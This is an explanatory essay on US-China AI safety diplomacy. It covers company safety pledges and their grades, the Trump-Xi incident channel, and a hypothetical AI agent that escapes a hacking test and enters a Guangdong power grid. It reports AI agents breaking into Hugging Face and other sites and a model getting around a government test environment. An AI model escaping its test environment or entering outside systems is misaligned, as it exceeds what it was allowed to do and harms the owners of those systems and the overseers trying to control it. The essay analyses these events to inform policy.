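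In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close ties to the government. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw the promises as a sign of convergence. He had a good case on testing, but the two texts differ on what a company should do after a bad test result.

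| | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese industry alliance, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Test models before release, including with "red teams" that try to make them misbehave |
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own and publishes them | None |
| Halting development | Required if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | No such promise |
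| Other promises | Explain what part outsiders play in the process | Set up safety teams, protect data and infrastructure, disclose safety practices, and study newer risks |
| Legal force | None | None |

A Chinese signatory could discover a severe risk while testing a model and still release the model without breaking the alliance's promises. The release might still break the law, since Chinese companies need official permission to offer a chatbot to the public. But Lu of Eurasia Group notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that China focuses on the safety of applications and imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

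The Seoul commitments are stricter but let each company choose its own thresholds. One company could decide that a risk becomes intolerable when a model gives an expert noticeable help with a biological weapon, while another could wait until a beginner could make one with the model's help. Both would be meeting their commitments, even though they would behave very differently.

Zhipu signed both documents, so unlike DeepSeek and Alibaba, it has promised to halt development under some conditions. But it missed the Paris deadline for publishing a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them from mainland China. Mistral of France and Samsung of South Korea, which also signed in Seoul, are missing from the list too. The closest Chinese equivalent is a framework published in July 2025 by the Shanghai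 AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It sets "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should not cross.

### How graders compare the companies

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, publishes an AI Safety Index that covers companies in both countries. For the Winter 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and "existential safety", which covers a company's plans for controlling AI at or above human level. The evidence came from public documents and a voluntary company questionnaire. Independent experts graded each company in each area, and the institute combined their grades into a score on which an A is worth about 4 and an F 0.

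| Company | Country | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | United States | D | 1.17 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | United States | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | China | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.98 |

The American companies averaged about 1.9 and the Chinese ones about 1.0, but the gap came mostly from three American laboratories that scored well above everyone else. xAI and Meta scored about the same as the Chinese companies. A chief executive's statements about danger were a poor guide to his company's grade. Musk has warned of extinction for years and Wu has not, but their companies scored less than a fifth of a point apart. No company in either country scored above a D for existential safety, though several had named AGI or superintelligence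 as a goal.

The index mostly measures what companies disclose, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little will score badly. This may understate what Chinese laboratories do, since they answer to regulators in private and publish safety documents less often. The institute also campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, so a company that considers those limits unnecessary may not accept its choice of indicators. The grades date from December 2025, before Zhipu promised billions for understanding how AI makes decisions and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

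### Pledges and an accord

Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, had also made the best-known promise to pause training. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it committed to do so if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. It dropped this pledge in a new version in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

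Less than seven months later, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and his September essay proposed ways for companies to do so together. A critic could say that he was asking others for something his own company had just declined to promise, though the two positions are consistent if he thinks a company achieves little by stopping alone.

The new condition would work badly as a rule between close rivals. Two companies can't both be well ahead of each other, so if both adopted it, at most one would have to pause, and neither would if they were level. Chinese laboratories, which mostly consider themselves behind the Americans, would be exempt as long as that remained true.

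Anthropic then delayed its next model's pretraining that November, although its weakened pledge didn't require it to. A company under competitive pressure might instead be less cautious than its written policy. The weakened pledge is evidence that voluntary promises can change quickly, but it was a poor guide to what Anthropic did next.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no Chinese company signed it. Trump later set up a "Super Intelligence Force", which is designing ways for companies to report hacks and other AI incidents to the government.

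Companies can comply with the accord and still tell the government very little. Signatories promise to find and fix safety problems but not to notify regulators of them, and the accord sets no deadlines, as 李 and 赫德林 point out in *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, an opinion article in the Singaporean newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao* on what a US-China AI channel needs. Some states require companies to report incidents, but no federal law does. Two bills that might have changed this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The Super Intelligence Force is not a regulator, so its recommendations will have no effect until someone with legal power adopts them.

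The federal government also has little capacity to check for itself. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* compares the budgets of the American and British testing bodies. The American center has $15 million a year and its British counterpart has nearly $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. The lack of capacity matters for any agreement with China because Washington cannot pass on warnings it has not received.

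### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. The two governments had last held such talks in May 2024, under Biden, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao Qian, 2026). Xiao, the Tsinghua researcher who had criticized Amodei's essay in *Global Times*, favors practical cooperation alongside competition and doesn't think the two countries have to trust each other first.

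On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, before Xi's visit to Washington. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the two sides agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Experts told Lim and Kok that cybersecurity and crisis management were promising subjects because both countries were vulnerable, but that mistrust and accusations of AI theft were obstacles.

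The leaders announced the outcome later that week. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet on the summit, lists a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a passage in which the two countries also agree to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's Foreign Ministry announced both the dialogue and the channel but called the technology AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Neither announcement defined an incident or repeated the proposed limit to threats against national security.

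Trump made the agreement while promising to keep racing. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year. He said he did not want to share American AI with a country that was behind. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought this confidence helped, because a president who believes he is comfortably ahead has more room to approve talks. But the same belief gives Trump less reason to offer China anything in exchange for restraint. Chan considered an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

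Before the November summit, Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command. He also said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On November 17, the day before Trump landed in Shenzhen, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

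The United States had meanwhile given China a new reason for distrust. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that on November 16 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips through data centers in other countries. Amodei had asked for such action in September as part of his plan for a slowdown. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the restriction.

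Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19. The next day, Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but says nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump had recently replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technology outages, and the outages may have influenced the idea as much as Xi did.

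Bessent then announced a second agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the leaders had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* gives a narrower version, in which no major military operation may go ahead on an AI's decision alone.

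China's account supports only part of this. Xinhua's record of the Shenzhen meeting (2026), posted on the Cyberspace Administration's website, contains one sentence from Xi on the subject. Xi wants the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", as translated in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The record also lists "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy, as an area where Trump wanted more cooperation.

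| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel, September | Agreed | Agreed |
| Regular talks, September | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Joint guardrails, November | Trump says he and Xi agreed on them | No mention |
| Human role in military decisions, November | Bessent says the leaders agreed on it | Only a general statement that AI should stay under human control |

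Trump is the only public source for the agreement on guardrails. The official Chinese record doesn't mention it, but that doesn't prove he invented it. Such records are short, and this one also leaves out the incident channel, which Beijing had confirmed in September. The incident channel is better evidence of a shared norm because both governments have confirmed it in writing.

But the channel had made little visible progress by December. Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported on December 3 that the channel's status was unclear and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on it in Shenzhen. The governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised for November. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen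 even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### An agent that escapes a test

A hypothetical case shows how much remains to be settled. An American laboratory is testing how well an AI agent can hack into a simulated network. The agent gets onto the real internet through a badly configured server and starts copying files from an electricity company in Guangdong. The company notices after five hours and traces the intrusion to computers in the United States. The laboratory notices after nine hours and shuts the agent down.

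For those four hours, Chinese officials know that someone in America is inside their power grid, but nobody in America knows it is happening. The Chinese officials can't tell whether it is a laboratory accident or an attack by American intelligence. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, made the same point after OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. If agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, he wrote, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

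**Definition.** The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in the same article, asks whether the word covers a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash. Even a definition limited to runaway agents could be broad or narrow:

| Event | Any escape from a test | Entry into an outsider's systems | Entry into systems in the other country |
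|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 gets around a British government test environment, August 2026 | Counts | Counts only if it reached such systems | Does not count |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| The invented agent enters the Guangdong electricity company | Counts | Counts | Counts |

The narrow definition in the last column would be the easiest for the two governments to accept, because neither would have to disclose accidents at home. It would also have excluded both real cases, which were useful warnings of what might happen next. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke asked the two countries to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report.

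**Threshold.** A broad definition needs a minimum level of seriousness, or the people on duty will stop paying attention. In a hypothetical country whose laboratories had 500 minor escapes a year, five of which reached foreign computers, reporting every escape would produce about ten alerts a week, 99 percent of them irrelevant to the other side. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster, requires a state to report an accident if it releases radioactive material that could cross a border and matter to another country's safety. The two governments could likewise base a rule for agents on where harm might spread, without deciding how intelligent an agent is.

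But radiation is easier to measure than the threat from an escaped agent. An agent that copies some files may be harmless, or it may have left behind software that will shut down the grid a week later. So the governments would need to report an incident before they knew how serious it was, and correct the report afterward.

In the hypothetical case, the laboratory would have to tell the US government before the government could tell China. Without a federal duty to report, the laboratory's lawyers might advise it to wait. If it wanted to report, it could choose among the Super Intelligence Force, the Commerce Department's testing center and the Treasury, whose secretary has led the talks with China.

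A warning from Washington to Beijing would face a different difficulty. Beijing has much more power over its companies than Washington has over its own, and Delo reports that officials from two agencies have been visiting Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. But at least four agencies share responsibility for AI, and China has no central body for AI safety. Many of the people best able to understand an AI agent's actions work at research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. The warning might therefore reach an official who could order a laboratory to act but couldn't judge whether the warning made sense.

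Someone also has to answer when the other side calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article for the Institute for Security and Technology in California, recommends "a habit of talking". Regular test messages and small reports would give both sides practice before a call in which one had to admit to breaking into the other's power grid.

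A warning that an AI agent has escaped would be hard to verify, because a government could use the same story to cover up spying. If American intelligence were caught breaking into an electricity company, it could blame a laboratory accident. Sharing the laboratory's records would help, but they might reveal how the model works, and Chinese officials could suspect that they were forged. China hasn't proposed anything like Amodei's embedded evaluators, though The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments.

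The timing of a warning may show better than the records whether a break-in was spying or an accident. A spy who reports his own break-in before the victim notices loses whatever access he gained, while a laboratory that has had a real accident loses little by reporting early. Once the victim has complained, a spy loses almost nothing by sending a warning. In the invented case, the laboratory's warning came four hours too late to help show that the break-in was an accident. A rule that companies must report within an hour would do little good if they took nine hours to notice, so the channel also depends on how well laboratories monitor their agents.

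### The steps from words to rules

The hope that shared talk of danger will lead to shared rules depends on a series of claims:

1. Leaders in both countries name the same danger.
2. They mean the same thing by it.
3. They take it seriously enough to give something up.
4. Each government expects to be better off with a common rule than without one.
5. Whoever agrees to the rule can make the laboratories follow it.
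6. Each side can tell whether the other is following it.

The record only partly supports the argument that similar talk will lead to a shared norm of slowing AI development. Xi and Altman have both warned that people could lose control of AI, but Xi may mean something broader by control than Altman does. Caution has set back some companies, mainly in the United States, and no Chinese company leader has publicly offered to slow down.

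A slowdown most clearly fails the test of whether each government would be better off with a common rule. Chinese officials think it would leave China behind, while Trump thinks it would let China catch up. Sharing a goal makes agreement harder. Now that Wu and Tang have named the same goal as American leaders, each side's progress looks more like a threat to the other. At the press conference where he announced joint guardrails, Trump also said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Beijing trade professor whom the newspaper quotes, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks together while keeping its technological advantage.

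A slowdown would also be hard to impose and verify. No chief executive can bind rival companies, Trump doesn't want a law that would, and outsiders can't easily see what a data center is being used for.

Incident warnings avoid several of these difficulties. The two governments need to agree on the fact that an agent has entered a foreign computer system, but not on whether the agent is a step toward AGI. Sending a warning doesn't require either country to give up chips, customers or its position in the AI race. Either country could also need to send or receive a warning, since American agents have already broken into other organizations' systems and a Chinese model has already got around a test environment. A warning rule would therefore protect both sides equally, which makes it easier to accept than a rule that preserves the leader's position.

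The warnings still fail at the step from governments to laboratories, at least in the United States, because companies have no federal duty to report. This failure is easier to fix than the others because Congress could require reports without negotiating with Beijing. The Democrats who will control both chambers after the November elections may be more willing to do so. China could include a similar duty in the national AI law it is drafting.

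A narrow rule can also be almost meaningless. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and Bessent's announcement extends the same idea to other military operations. Neither agreement needed a definition of AGI. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Nobody has said, for example, whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. An army that let software choose its targets could have an officer press a button afterward and claim to comply. An incident channel is somewhat easier to check, because a victim who finds an intruder and received no warning has some evidence that the other side broke the rule or failed to notice its own agent.

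People who want a slowdown could object that small agreements let politicians look responsible while laboratories carry on as before. Trump has already given them grounds by promising guardrails and promising no brakes within two months of each other. Still, a joint slowdown would need agreed definitions, officials who know each other and some experience of checking each other's claims, and an incident channel is an easy way to develop all three. The danger is that both governments stop there, because the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to would not require a laboratory to report that it was using its agents to build a far more capable successor, as long as none of the agents escaped.
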